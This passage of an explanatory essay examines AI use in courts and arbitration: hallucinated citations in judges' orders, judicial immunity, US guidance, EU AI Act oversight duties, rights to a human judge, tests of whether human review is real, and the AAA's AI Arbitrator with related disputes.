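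On appeal, different judges consider the question. In Georgia, the wife's appeal won her a new hearing but did not reopen the divorce. The appeals court also ordered the husband's lawyer to pay her $2,500, the most its rules allow, which may not have covered the cost of her appeal. A party can sometimes ask a higher court instead for a writ of mandamus, an order that a judge do something the law requires.

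A disciplinary complaint may change how a judge works, but it does not reverse the ruling. In the federal cases, both judges said they had taken appropriate action over the intern's or clerk's conduct. Their letters to the judiciary's administrators, which the senator then published, were a form of public accountability but not a disciplinary proceeding.

Federal judges can sanction lawyers, and people representing themselves, for improper filings (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). A tenant who cites a case invented by a chatbot could therefore have to pay a penalty, while a judge who issues an order citing one would probably only have to correct it.

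### Suing the judge

A party who believes that a judge let AI decide the case might also try to sue the judge. T. Matthew Phillips sued Mari Parlade, the state judge in his family-court case, in Nevada federal court. He holds a California law licence but represented himself. Parlade had denied five of his motions as frivolous in one document, because they lacked the heading "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES" that local rules require. According to Yona, in *No Can Sue*, Phillips said that his motions did have the heading, but not in capital letters. He took this as proof that Parlade had relied entirely on AI and had not looked at the motions herself.

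The mistake is poor proof of AI use, because an LLM would normally recognise the heading in small letters. It looks more like the work of a simple text search or a very strict clerk. Phillips had also filed at least ten federal cases over alleged misconduct related to state courts, none of them successful, according to a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025). She told him to explain why the court should not restrict his future filings.

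Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed his case, *Phillips v. Parlade*, on 12 August 2026. She relied on judicial immunity, which protects judges from civil liability for their rulings even if they made a mistake, acted maliciously or exceeded their authority. The two exceptions are acts that are not judicial, such as hitting someone, and acts in "clear absence of all jurisdiction". A standard example of the second is a probate judge, who deals with wills, trying someone for a crime.

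Phillips claimed that both exceptions applied. He argued that a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" is not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegates 100% of a decision has no jurisdiction to issue it. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts consider four factors:

- whether it is a normal function of a judge
- whether the events took place in the judge's chambers
- whether the dispute centred on a case pending before that judge
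- whether the events arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity

The law professor Eugene Volokh quotes Navarro's reasoning in Reason. She held that issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function and that the dispute was about Phillips's pending case. Phillips had not alleged that anything happened outside chambers, and he had cited no legal authority for the claim that relying on AI removes a judge's jurisdiction.

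None of the four factors concerns how the judge reached her decision. Immunity seems right here if the losing party has a realistic way to appeal. One could argue that immunity exists to let judges exercise independent judgment without fear of lawsuits, so a judge who exercised no judgment does not deserve it. But a court could apply that exception only by investigating how the judge had decided. Anyone who lost a case could then demand an investigation by alleging that AI wrote the ruling, and Phillips's record suggests that some people would do so repeatedly.

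Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether a ruling made entirely by AI would be valid. She also did not rule that judges may legally or ethically delegate decisions to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. Volokh notes that litigants can still raise such objections in a state appeal, a petition for mandamus or disciplinary proceedings. An American appeals court could therefore agree with Colombia's Constitutional Court that a judge who lets AI decide a case breaches due process.

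### The federal guidance

The federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their orders. An advisory task force had written it. The Administrative Office summarised its advice for Grassley:

- Do not delegate core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases.
- Use extreme caution when AI helps with a novel legal question.
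- Review and independently verify everything AI produces.
- Remember that you are accountable for any work AI assisted with.
- Consider whether to disclose the use of AI, and to whom.

These are recommendations, and the last one gives the parties no assurance that they will hear about AI use. The judiciary has not published the guidance itself, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting, so a party can't compare what a judge did with the full text.

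Neals's rule on staff use of AI was already stricter than this guidance, and an intern broke it. Advice to verify AI output also would not help if a draft could still reach the docket unverified. A more useful rule would require a named person to confirm, before the court issues an order, that every case exists and every quotation matches its source.

By late September 2026, no permanent national policy had replaced the interim guidance. InternetUA reports that Sidney Thomas, the federal appeals judge who leads the 24-member task force, said the group had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations. He expected further proposals within the next year, which would go to the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body.

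Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy on AI use, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). In the Northwestern survey, published in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), one in three judges permitted AI use in chambers and one in four had no official policy. State courts make their own rules, so the federal guidance would not have applied to the Georgia divorce. Law360 also reports that the National Center for State Courts knows of no state court system that specifically requires AI training for judges.

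The judiciary has also considered formal rules, but the main proposal, Rule 707, covers machine-generated evidence, not judges' own use of AI. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reports that officials are moving towards shelving the rulemaking project.

Some judges have set stricter rules for themselves. Sarah Smith, a state judge in Illinois, issued a standing order explaining how she uses AI, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*. She uses it to research law, organise complex cases and look for weaknesses in rulings, but not to establish facts or apply the law to them. She already required lawyers to disclose some of their AI use to each other, and thought it unfair not to meet the same standard herself. The parties can learn her general practice from the order, but not necessarily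 which parts of the ruling in their case AI helped with.

Thomas also described AI uses that help people without lawyers. They filed 49% of appeals last year in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Many write their filings by hand, and the court uses AI to turn them into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also use AI to check whether filings meet formal requirements. Jeffrey Sutton, a judge on the Sixth Circuit, said the AI does not reject the appeal when a filing falls short, and the clerk's office tells the person to correct and resubmit it. Under that procedure, Phillips would have received a notice about his heading instead of having five motions denied.

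## The European Union's rule that a human must decide, and whether human review is real

The American federal guidance advises judges to leave decisions to humans. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further by imposing binding duties on the companies that make AI systems for courts and on the courts that use them.

### Which court tools count as high-risk

The Act reserves its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify. Point 8(a), reprinted in SpringLex (2024), covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to particular facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration and mediation.

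Some listed systems escape through Article 6(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. It exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. The system must also meet one of several conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or improving work that a person has already finished. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* applies these rules to typical court software:

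| What the tool does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts judgments in small claims | High-risk, no exemption |
| Reads the facts, selects the relevant law and precedents, and suggests how they apply | High-risk, no exemption |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Listed but exempt, unless it also recommends whether to admit the claim |
| Improves the style of a judgment the judge wrote | Exempt |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for facts it overlooks | Exempt |
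| Builds a timeline from the evidence, or searches it | Not covered |
| Transcribes hearings | Not covered |
| Assigns cases by workload, anonymises judgments or checks that fees are paid | Not covered |

A company can't avoid the rules by splitting its product into harmless-looking parts. If one module extracts the facts, another finds similar cases and a third suggests wording for the ruling, the Commission assesses them together.

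The Commission leaves timelines out because they organise evidence without evaluating it. This seems generous, since someone or something has to select the events. If the timeline in the deposit case omits the proof of posting on day 29, the judge may never consider the landlord's main defence.

The exemption for checking a finished draft makes more sense. A judge who has written her decision has had to think about the case, and a tool that then points out an unanswered argument can make her think again. The tool loses the exemption if it suggests how she should answer a factual question.

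According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, adding human oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk category under the Commission's draft guidelines, because high-risk systems must have it anyway. The guidelines were still a draft in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), so details could change.

### What the Act requires of the human

The rule that a human must decide comes from Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act, under which AI may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but does not create a duty by itself, so the principle has less legal force than its wording suggests. The Act's list of banned practices does not include the use of AI as a judge.

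Two articles contain the working rules. Article 14 is mainly a design requirement for the maker. The system must let the person who oversees it:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system

Article 26 requires a court that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

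An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. A system that meets these standards is presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, was ready, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

Courts may also be able to use older systems for a while before the Act applies to them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already in use on the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The 2024 text made an exception for systems meant for public authorities, which had to comply by August 2030 even if their design did not change. If that deadline still stands, a court that installs a drafting tool in November 2027 could use it for more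 than two years before the duties apply.

### A judgment signed in two minutes

Suppose a small-claims court buys a tool that drafts a 900-word judgment from a tenant's claim, the landlord's reply and their documents. The judge opens the draft and signs it two minutes later. At 250 words a minute, she could have read about 500 words of it and none of the documents.

The tool is high-risk because it matches the Commission's example. Its maker must therefore give the judge a way to reject the draft and enough information to understand the tool's limits. The court must make sure she has the right training and authority.

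She would easily meet most of these requirements. She has a law degree, has perhaps taken a one-day course on the software, and has full authority to write a different judgment. The court is more likely to fall short on its duty to support her. If it expects her to sign 200 drafts in a day, spending two minutes on each would take six hours and forty minutes. One could argue that nobody can oversee anything at that pace, but the Act sets no minimum time, does not require the judge to open the case file, and does not define what counts as reviewing a draft.

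Enforcement would also be difficult because regulators may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. There is good reason for this restriction, since governments could otherwise use regulators to put pressure on judges. A regulator could inspect the tool and the court's training records, but would have trouble asking what the judge did in those two minutes.

The court must tell the tenant that it used a high-risk system, and she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the court could truthfully reply that the tool prepared a draft and a judge reviewed and signed it, and she would learn little from that.

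UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published its *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* in December 2025. Like the AI Act, they call for human oversight and treat AI as support for judges rather than a replacement. But they are advice for courts worldwide, and no regulator can fine a court for ignoring them. Their one advantage is that they address individual judges as well as court administrations. The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, so a judge in Lyon who asks a general chatbot about a case, as the judge in Cartagena did, may be using something outside Annex III, although a court that repurposes a general product for judging can take on the maker's duties. UNESCO's advice applies to the judge whichever software she uses.

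### The argument for a right to a human judge

The tenant might have a stronger case under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It guarantees a fair hearing before "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law", but does not specify that the tribunal must be human. Those who think it implies a human judge have four main arguments.

One concern is judicial independence. In *Why a Human Court?*, Górski (2023) quotes the scholar Gentile's warning that a government could influence rulings through the data centres, the training data or the algorithm's design. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, went further in his *Keynote Speech* (2025) at Durham University. He argued that a machine can mimic independence but never have it, because its programming and training dictate its response.

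Vos acknowledged that upbringing and education shape human judges too, but replied that we already understand the word "independent" to allow for such differences between people. For him, the crucial difference is that machines have no emotions or empathy and cannot show mercy. But this has little to do with independence, since a judge who never shows mercy may not be under anyone's influence. Górski's account is more convincing. He takes independence to mean that nobody outside the court interferes with its decisions, and concludes that an AI system with good technical safeguards could meet that test about as well as a person. He adds that experts could inspect an AI's dataset but not a judge's mind. That advantage disappears if the court buys an LLM whose maker keeps the training data secret.

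The argument from the right to be heard is stronger. The European Court of Human Rights requires a tribunal to examine the parties' arguments and evidence properly. In *Cupiał v. Poland*, it criticised Polish courts for neither responding to an applicant's allegations nor trying to analyse them. Górski stresses that this duty is separate from the duty to give reasons. An LLM can write a page that answers each of the tenant's points even if no human has considered any of them. If the AI system is not a tribunal, its analysis can't count as the tribunal's examination, so the judge has to examine the case herself, which would take more than two minutes in any dispute with real evidence.

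One objection is that judges have long signed drafts written by their clerks. But a clerk is a legally trained person who has read the file and whom the judge can question. Even so, a judge who signs a clerk's draft without reading it has not examined the case either.

Górski also doubts that an AI system could give a case proper consideration. He argues that it can't keep up with changing social attitudes, such as how much exaggeration the public accepts in political criticism, or weigh unpredictable combinations of evidence. He allows that simple disputes, such as those over unpaid invoices, might be different. He wrote in 2023 and limited these arguments to the AI of that time, so they are now weak support for a permanent rule. His other objection is less dated. Courts are a branch of government that sometimes has to restrain the others, and it is fair to ask who should hold that power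 even if an AI system could use it competently.

A third argument is based on dignity. In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley reads Article 6 in light of human dignity, which she takes to include protection from dehumanisation. She argues that people risk dehumanisation when nobody hears them or when they face a decision made without human judgment or empathy. She concludes that this strongly suggests keeping human judges at the core of the process. The argument's main strength is that it doesn't depend on how accurate the machine is. It is less clear how much dignity a tenant gains when a human signs her judgment without reading it, and she might also find it undignified to wait two years for $900.

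The last argument is that a court's reasons must be answerable, meaning that the parties can challenge them and someone has to respond. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, base the right to an explanation of court AI on this ability to contest a decision. Suppose the draft says that posting does not count as delivery. To decide what to challenge on appeal, the landlord needs to know whether the judge accepts that reading of the statute or approved it without examining it.

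### Huq's reply, and the questions Vos asked

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejected a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered several justifications, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that machines don't treat people as individuals, and harm to others. He found that none supports a general right. He proposed that courts usually enforce "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

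In statistics, a system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% chance of missing court should miss it. A right to a well-calibrated system would let a defendant challenge one that gave people like him a 20% risk when only 10% of them missed court. Huq also wanted this right to address due process, privacy and discrimination.

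His proposal would give people a remedy for bad decisions, which a right to a human judge does not. A human judge can be inaccurate or prejudiced, and it doesn't help someone who loses for that reason that the judge was human. But the proposal works best for predictions. A bail score forecasts whether someone will miss court, and the court later finds out. No later event shows whether posting a list counts as delivering it, or what equal treatment requires of a landlord. Some person or institution has to settle those questions before anyone can measure how often a machine gets them right.

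In his Durham speech, Vos assumed that AI would become highly capable and asked whether judicial decisions differ from other decisions or from legal advice, and what rights people need beyond Article 6.

Vos was "absolutely sure" that judicial decisions differ from those of governments and companies, because people can challenge government and company decisions in court, while a court's own decision is "the end of the road". Judicial decisions also differ from legal advice, which does not automatically affect anyone's rights. Neither difference rules out an AI system that decides first and leaves an appeal to a human, since its ruling would not be final. Vos recognised this, and thought that people with personal injury claims might well prefer a quick AI award to a similar one from a judge two years later, especially if they could still appeal.

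Vos concluded that an AI system is probably not an independent and impartial tribunal under Article 6, though he could see both sides. He worried that any judicial decision informed by machine learning might therefore breach the article. That seems too strict, because a textbook is not an independent tribunal either, and judges may read textbooks as long as they make the decision themselves.

Vos's last question, the one that matters most for the two-minute judgment, was whether judges should be allowed simply to endorse what AI recommends. AI will be faster and cheaper than judges, and checking its advice in every case will be slow and expensive. He left the question mostly open, but a right to a human judge would not help much if judges could simply endorse the AI's advice.

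### Why the public may not notice

People tend to think a procedure is less fair when a machine decides. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia called this the human-AI fairness gap in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. They and two other researchers then tested whether adding a human would close it.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants rated the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who looked at an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. According to Yoan Hermstrüwer's 2026 talk of the same title in Hong Kong, the experiments were online and assigned participants to the procedures at random. Some participants read that the human judge's review was thorough, and others that it was brief.

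The participants rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human alone. Adding a human reviewer closed the gap, even when the review was brief. So a judge who spends two minutes on a review might support public confidence nearly as much as a careful one.

Adding a human reviewer completely closed the gap between ratings of the algorithm and the human court among White and conservative participants, but only partly closed it among Black liberals. The abstracts of the paper and the talk do not explain the difference. Perhaps a human reviewer reassures only people who already trust human judges, and Black Americans have reasons to trust them less.

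The participants were judging other people's cases on a screen. A tenant who has just lost $900 may care more than they did about whether anyone read her receipts. The research also doesn't all agree. In some earlier work, people rated procedures with heavy human involvement as the fairest, but they rated a procedure with little human involvement as highly as a human deciding alone.

Giving reasons can also make automated decisions seem fairer. Henning and Langenbach (2024) concluded this in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, using data from 4,250 participants in three public decision-making scenarios. This effect is welcome if the reasons are sound, but an LLM can produce fluent reasons for either side, so a court could make its decisions seem fairer without improving them.

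Chen and colleagues warn that their result creates a risk of human-washing, the use of nominal human review to make a machine's decision look legitimate. This could happen without anyone intending to deceive. A court under pressure to save money might cut review time from twenty minutes to ten, then five, then two. If the public rated the procedure as equally fair after each cut, complaints would give the court no reason to stop.

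A tenant who thinks the procedure was fair may also be less likely to appeal. But appeals are one of the main ways courts discover mistakes, and only the opposing party had noticed the false citations in the American orders.

### How to tell whether review is real

The simplest evidence of real review is how long it took. The software could record when the judge opened the draft, which documents she looked at and when she signed. If she spent two minutes on a 900-word judgment and forty pages of evidence, she did not read them. A longer time proves less, because she may have left the draft open while doing something else. Comparing her times across cases is more informative. A judge who reads carefully should usually spend longer on a disputed claim with a thick file than on an unpaid invoice that nobody contests. If her times are all about the same, she is probably not reading the files.

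Courts could also count how often judges override the system. Suppose earlier tests found that 5% of its drafts reach the wrong result, and a judge signs 200 drafts without changing any result. If errors are independent and her cases are like those in the tests, the chance that all 200 drafts were right is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500, so she has almost certainly signed some wrong judgments.

A high override rate does not prove that the judge is helping, however. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 cases right, each case has two possible outcomes, and three judges review its drafts:

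| Judge | Wrong drafts corrected (of 10) | Right drafts rejected (of 90) | Override rate | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews carefully | 8 | 2 | 10% | 96 |
| Rejects drafts at random | 1 | 9 | 10% | 82 |
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 90 |

The first two judges have the same override rate, but one judge's changes improve the system's drafts and the other's make them worse. To tell the two judges apart, the court needs to know which drafts were wrong. It could ask a second judge to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the drafts. It could also put a few drafts with deliberate errors in the judge's queue, as airport security tests its staff by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. The court would have to make sure that no planted error reached the parties.

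Courts would get the best evidence by having judges write down their provisional decision and main reasons before they see the AI's advice. Suppose the judge first writes that posting is enough and the landlord wins, then reads a draft that favours the tenant and changes her mind. Her notes would show what changed, and she could explain why. If she changes her mind whenever the system disagrees, even when the draft cites a case that does not exist, the court has found automation bias. This method also gives the parties better reason to believe that a human considered their arguments.

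It would use up much of the time the tool is supposed to save. A court could limit it to a random tenth of cases, if judges do not learn which ones until they open the file. They might still be more careful in the sampled cases than in the rest, so the court should compare the results with time records and overrides across all cases.

None of these tests shows that review treats different groups fairly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment that courts could adapt to check this. Participants made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation related to the AI's fairness, in varying order. The explanations made the decisions fairer. Comparing the same people under each condition helps separate the effect of the advice from differences between people. A court could run a similar experiment with judges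 and old case files, and check whether the judges catch errors against tenants without lawyers as often as errors against companies.

Judges may object that timing them threatens their independence, and a court president could misuse a record of who works slowly. Publishing figures for each court rather than each judge would reduce this danger. The parties to a case need more specific information, such as a note in the ruling stating whether the judge reached a view before seeing the draft and whether the judge changed the outcome. The tenant could then judge whether a human had already considered her case or would do so for the first time on appeal.

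## The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree that a private arbitrator, rather than a court, will decide it. Courts enforce the arbitrator's decision, called an award, and can overturn it only on narrow grounds.

Arbitration is a natural first place to try an AI judge because the parties can consent to it. Two companies can agree to let software draft the decision in their own dispute, whereas a court that uses software to draft its judgments imposes this on people who never chose it. On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit founded in 1926, launched the AI Arbitrator. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes it as the first tool from a major arbitration body that generates awards. The firm also reports that an AAA representative stressed that the service is voluntary.

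### From claim to draft award

Despite its name, the AI Arbitrator has a person sign every award. At launch, it took only two-party construction disputes without live witnesses, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, an AI firm owned by the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*. The system has probably learned any bad habits shared by the arbitrators who wrote those awards.

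The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) *AI Arbitrator* page sets out the steps. Each side uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises them, and each side can correct the summary of its own case. *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution* sums up this step as one question to the party, "Did I get it right?" The system then produces a summary of the whole dispute, with a timeline and a list of key issues. Both sides can comment on it, and the human arbitrator sees their comments.

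The parties see nothing more until the award. The system summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit them, and then analyses each issue. The arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis before the system drafts an award. The arbitrator can then approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. Judge Rodriguez in Texas, by contrast, sometimes has AI draft a ruling, but only after he has decided the case.

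The AAA says that the arbitrator checks every output for logic, fairness and legal soundness. But it has published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the file, according to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*

The AAA also describes the software's role in two ways. Its website calls the system mainly an analytical and summarising tool, and says that only the human decides. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), however, the parties consent to have the AI system make "a preliminary decision", which the human reviews, revises as needed and finalises. The consent clause in the 2025 version, which was in force at launch, did not mention revising.

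### An unpaid invoice

Suppose an electrician bills a builder $18,000 for rewiring an office. The builder accepts $12,000 of this but refuses to pay $6,000 for extra sockets, because their contract requires a signed order for extra work. The electrician has only an email from the builder's site manager that reads "fine, go ahead". Under the 2026 rules, the case would go like this:

| Step | What happens | What a party can do |
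|---|---|---|
| Filing | The electrician files a claim and pays $2,500. | The builder has 10 business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the electrician gets the money back. |
| Submissions | The electrician files his case, the builder answers and the electrician replies, with 10 business days for each. | Either side can ask for one five-day extension for each submission. |
| Choosing the human | The AI system picks an arbitrator from the AAA's roster, who must disclose any conflict of interest. | Either side can object, for example for bias. The AAA then replaces the arbitrator. |
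| Feedback | The system's case summary leaves out the email. | The electrician can point this out, and the arbitrator will see his comment. |
| Draft | The system drafts an award of $12,000, because an email is not a signed order. | Nothing, since neither side sees the draft. |
| Award | The arbitrator changes or approves the draft and signs it, within five business days of the feedback deadline. | Either side has 10 business days to ask for the correction of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. |

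If the builder had approved extra work by email all year, an experienced arbitrator might hold that the builder had given up the right to insist on a signature. If the arbitrator misses this point and signs the draft, the electrician can't raise it later within the service, because misreading a contract is not a clerical error.

The electrician could also lose through a filing mistake. The American Arbitration Association has the system and the arbitrator consider only what the parties include in their submissions. If he attached the email to his original claim, it doesn't count unless he includes it again in his submission. On a strict reading, the same rule covers legal arguments, so a party without a lawyer might lose because he didn't know the argument that would have won.

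A party would struggle to prove that the arbitrator had signed without thinking, because parties never see the draft and, by using the service, agree not to call the arbitrator or the AAA's staff as witnesses. This secrecy would make nominal review, and therefore human-washing, hard to detect.

### Speed, cost and cases so far

The AAA says the service is 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper than an ordinary documents-only arbitration. Three weeks before the launch, the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed similar figures to "early testing". Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had not issued its first award as of March 2026. The original figures therefore came from tests rather than real disputes, and they don't measure accuracy.

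The AAA has also claimed that the time per case can fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). That would be a cut of 40–50%, about twice as large as in the other claim. The parties would have to file early to achieve it. If the electrician and the builder used all the time allowed, the steps in the table would take 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the feedback stage.

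One reason for the slow start is that both sides must agree to use the service. The builder has little incentive to agree, since a quick, cheap process would probably make it pay sooner. In May 2026 the AAA still planned to extend the service to other kinds of disputes later in the year.

### Whether software can be an arbitrator

The human signature helps the AAA avoid an unsettled legal question. The Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 statute that governs most arbitration in the United States, requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms but does not clearly define arbitration. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that this requirement might extend to an agreement to let AI decide. But she questioned whether courts would enforce an award that no human had approved.

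A company called Arbitrus.ai already offers an AI system that decides disputes by itself. *Yellow alert for arbitration*, a post on the legal blog Letters Blogatory, imagines a contract under which someone settles any dispute by tossing a coin and writing down the result. Both sides have agreed to this and the written result names a winner, but it seems odd to call it an award. The example suggests that consent alone does not turn a procedure into arbitration. It doesn't settle whether an LLM's decision counts as arbitration, because an LLM's output, unlike a coin toss, depends on the evidence and arguments.

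In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis (2026) asks whether an English court would enforce a fully automated decision in a construction dispute. He thinks it could not count as an arbitrator's award, because the Arbitration Act 1996 treats an arbitrator's authority as personal. The winner might instead call it an expert determination, in which the parties let a specialist such as an accountant settle a question. He argues that even when the expert is an accountancy firm, people in the firm still exercise the judgment.

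He thinks the winner's best option is to rely on contract law. Companies often agree that interest on late payments will follow the Bank of England's base rate, and no tribunal has to approve the figure. They could also agree to be bound by whatever the software produces. Meliniotis answers that the base rate is a public fact, whereas the software would have to weigh rival arguments and decide who is right. He would let courts enforce a settlement that the parties sign after reading the software's output, but not an advance promise to accept it. However, people make such promises about human arbitrators, so his objection depends on his view that a person must be responsible for the decision. No reported English case appears to have decided whether a promise to accept the software's output is enforceable.

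Under California's Senate Bill 574, an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, according to ComplexDiscovery. The legislature passed the bill on 31 August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to decide on it, according to Captain Compliance's *California Passes SB 574*. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) concluded from an early version that arbitrations based in California could not use the AI Arbitrator. The AAA could argue that its arbitrators delegate nothing because they make the final decision, but its own phrase "preliminary decision" weakens that argument. A complete ban might conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which limits how far states can interfere with arbitration.

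### LaPaglia v. Valve

The first court challenge to an award over an arbitrator's alleged use of AI involved a human arbitrator, not the AI Arbitrator. John LaPaglia, a gamer from Connecticut, brought an antitrust claim against Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. Michael Saydah, an AAA arbitrator, decided for Valve in a 29-page award on 7 January 2025, according to Shmatenko (2025) in *5 Takeaways from LaPaglia v. Valve*. In April, LaPaglia asked a federal court in San Diego to set the award aside.

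The Federal Arbitration Act lets a court vacate an award if the arbitrator was biased, committed misconduct or exceeded his powers. Courts generally can't reconsider the arbitrator's reasoning. LaPaglia alleged that Saydah had committed misconduct and exceeded his powers, according to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*. LaPaglia's agreement with Valve provided for "a neutral arbitrator" who would give reasons, and he argued that Saydah had broken it by outsourcing the decision to AI.

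LaPaglia's evidence was mixed. Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025) reports his allegation that Saydah told the parties he used AI to write articles and wanted to decide quickly because of a trip to the Galápagos. The award also contained statements that neither side had put in evidence, including one about horror content on the gaming platform Roblox. In his petition, LaPaglia called this a sign of hallucination because Roblox is a children's game without horror. But people do publish horror games on Roblox, and an arbitrator who knew the industry could have added the remark from memory. That might still be improper, because the parties had no chance to respond to it, but it would not show that Saydah had used AI.

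His lawyer's law clerk also asked ChatGPT whether the Roblox paragraph was AI-generated, and its answer was that the awkward, repetitive wording suggested it was. This is very weak evidence, since people also write that way. Valve replied that the petition itself cited an 1853 Virginia case for a quotation that does not appear in the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim* (2025) includes extracts from both sides' filings.

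In December 2025, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California granted Valve's motion to dismiss *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) because the court lacked jurisdiction. The Federal Arbitration Act does not give federal courts jurisdiction by itself, so LaPaglia needed either a question of federal law or a dispute between citizens of different states worth more than $75,000. The amount in dispute was too small. His original claim did concern federal law, but LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that under *Badgerow v. Walters*, a 2022 Supreme Court decision, a court may not look through the petition to the dispute behind it. The judge did not decide whether Saydah had used AI or whether it would have mattered.

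The electrician's $18,000 claim would face the same obstacle, so he would have to go to a state court. Even there, a mistake by the AI system might not be enough to overturn the award. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a hallucinated citation alone would justify setting aside an award under the federal act. The wife in the Georgia divorce case won a new hearing because the order relied on invented cases, but she was appealing a court order and might have had no remedy if she had lost in arbitration.

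Some lawyers argue that courts can also set aside an award for "manifest disregard of the law", which means that the arbitrator knew a clear rule and deliberately ignored it. The US Supreme Court declined in January 2026 to settle whether this ground exists, according to Bracewell (2026). Even if it does, this ground would rarely help against AI errors, because an arbitrator who fails to notice that a cited case is invented has not deliberately ignored the law.

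### Who chooses the model

Parties to an ordinary arbitration often put a lot of effort into choosing the arbitrator, since two arbitrators can reach different results on the same facts. If an AI system does most of the analysis, the choice of model could matter as much. Three people from Kleros, an online dispute resolution company, tested this in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. They gave different AI models the same files and instructions for 99 disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange.

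| Model | Decisions for the customer (of 99) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 |

The two Claude versions disagreed in 11 cases, and in ten of these the newer version ruled for the company where the older one had ruled for the customer. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split that lopsided would happen only about 1% of the time. The newer version applied a stricter burden of proof. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. The older version ruled for him because Lemon had no evidence that he had authorised the charge. The newer version also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer had not proved his case.

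The test shows that a company could improve its chances by naming a favourable model in its contracts, and that a model update could suddenly change the odds for everyone. It can't show which model was right. Opus 4.7 came closer than ChatGPT to the human jurors' original decisions, but the jurors may have been too generous.

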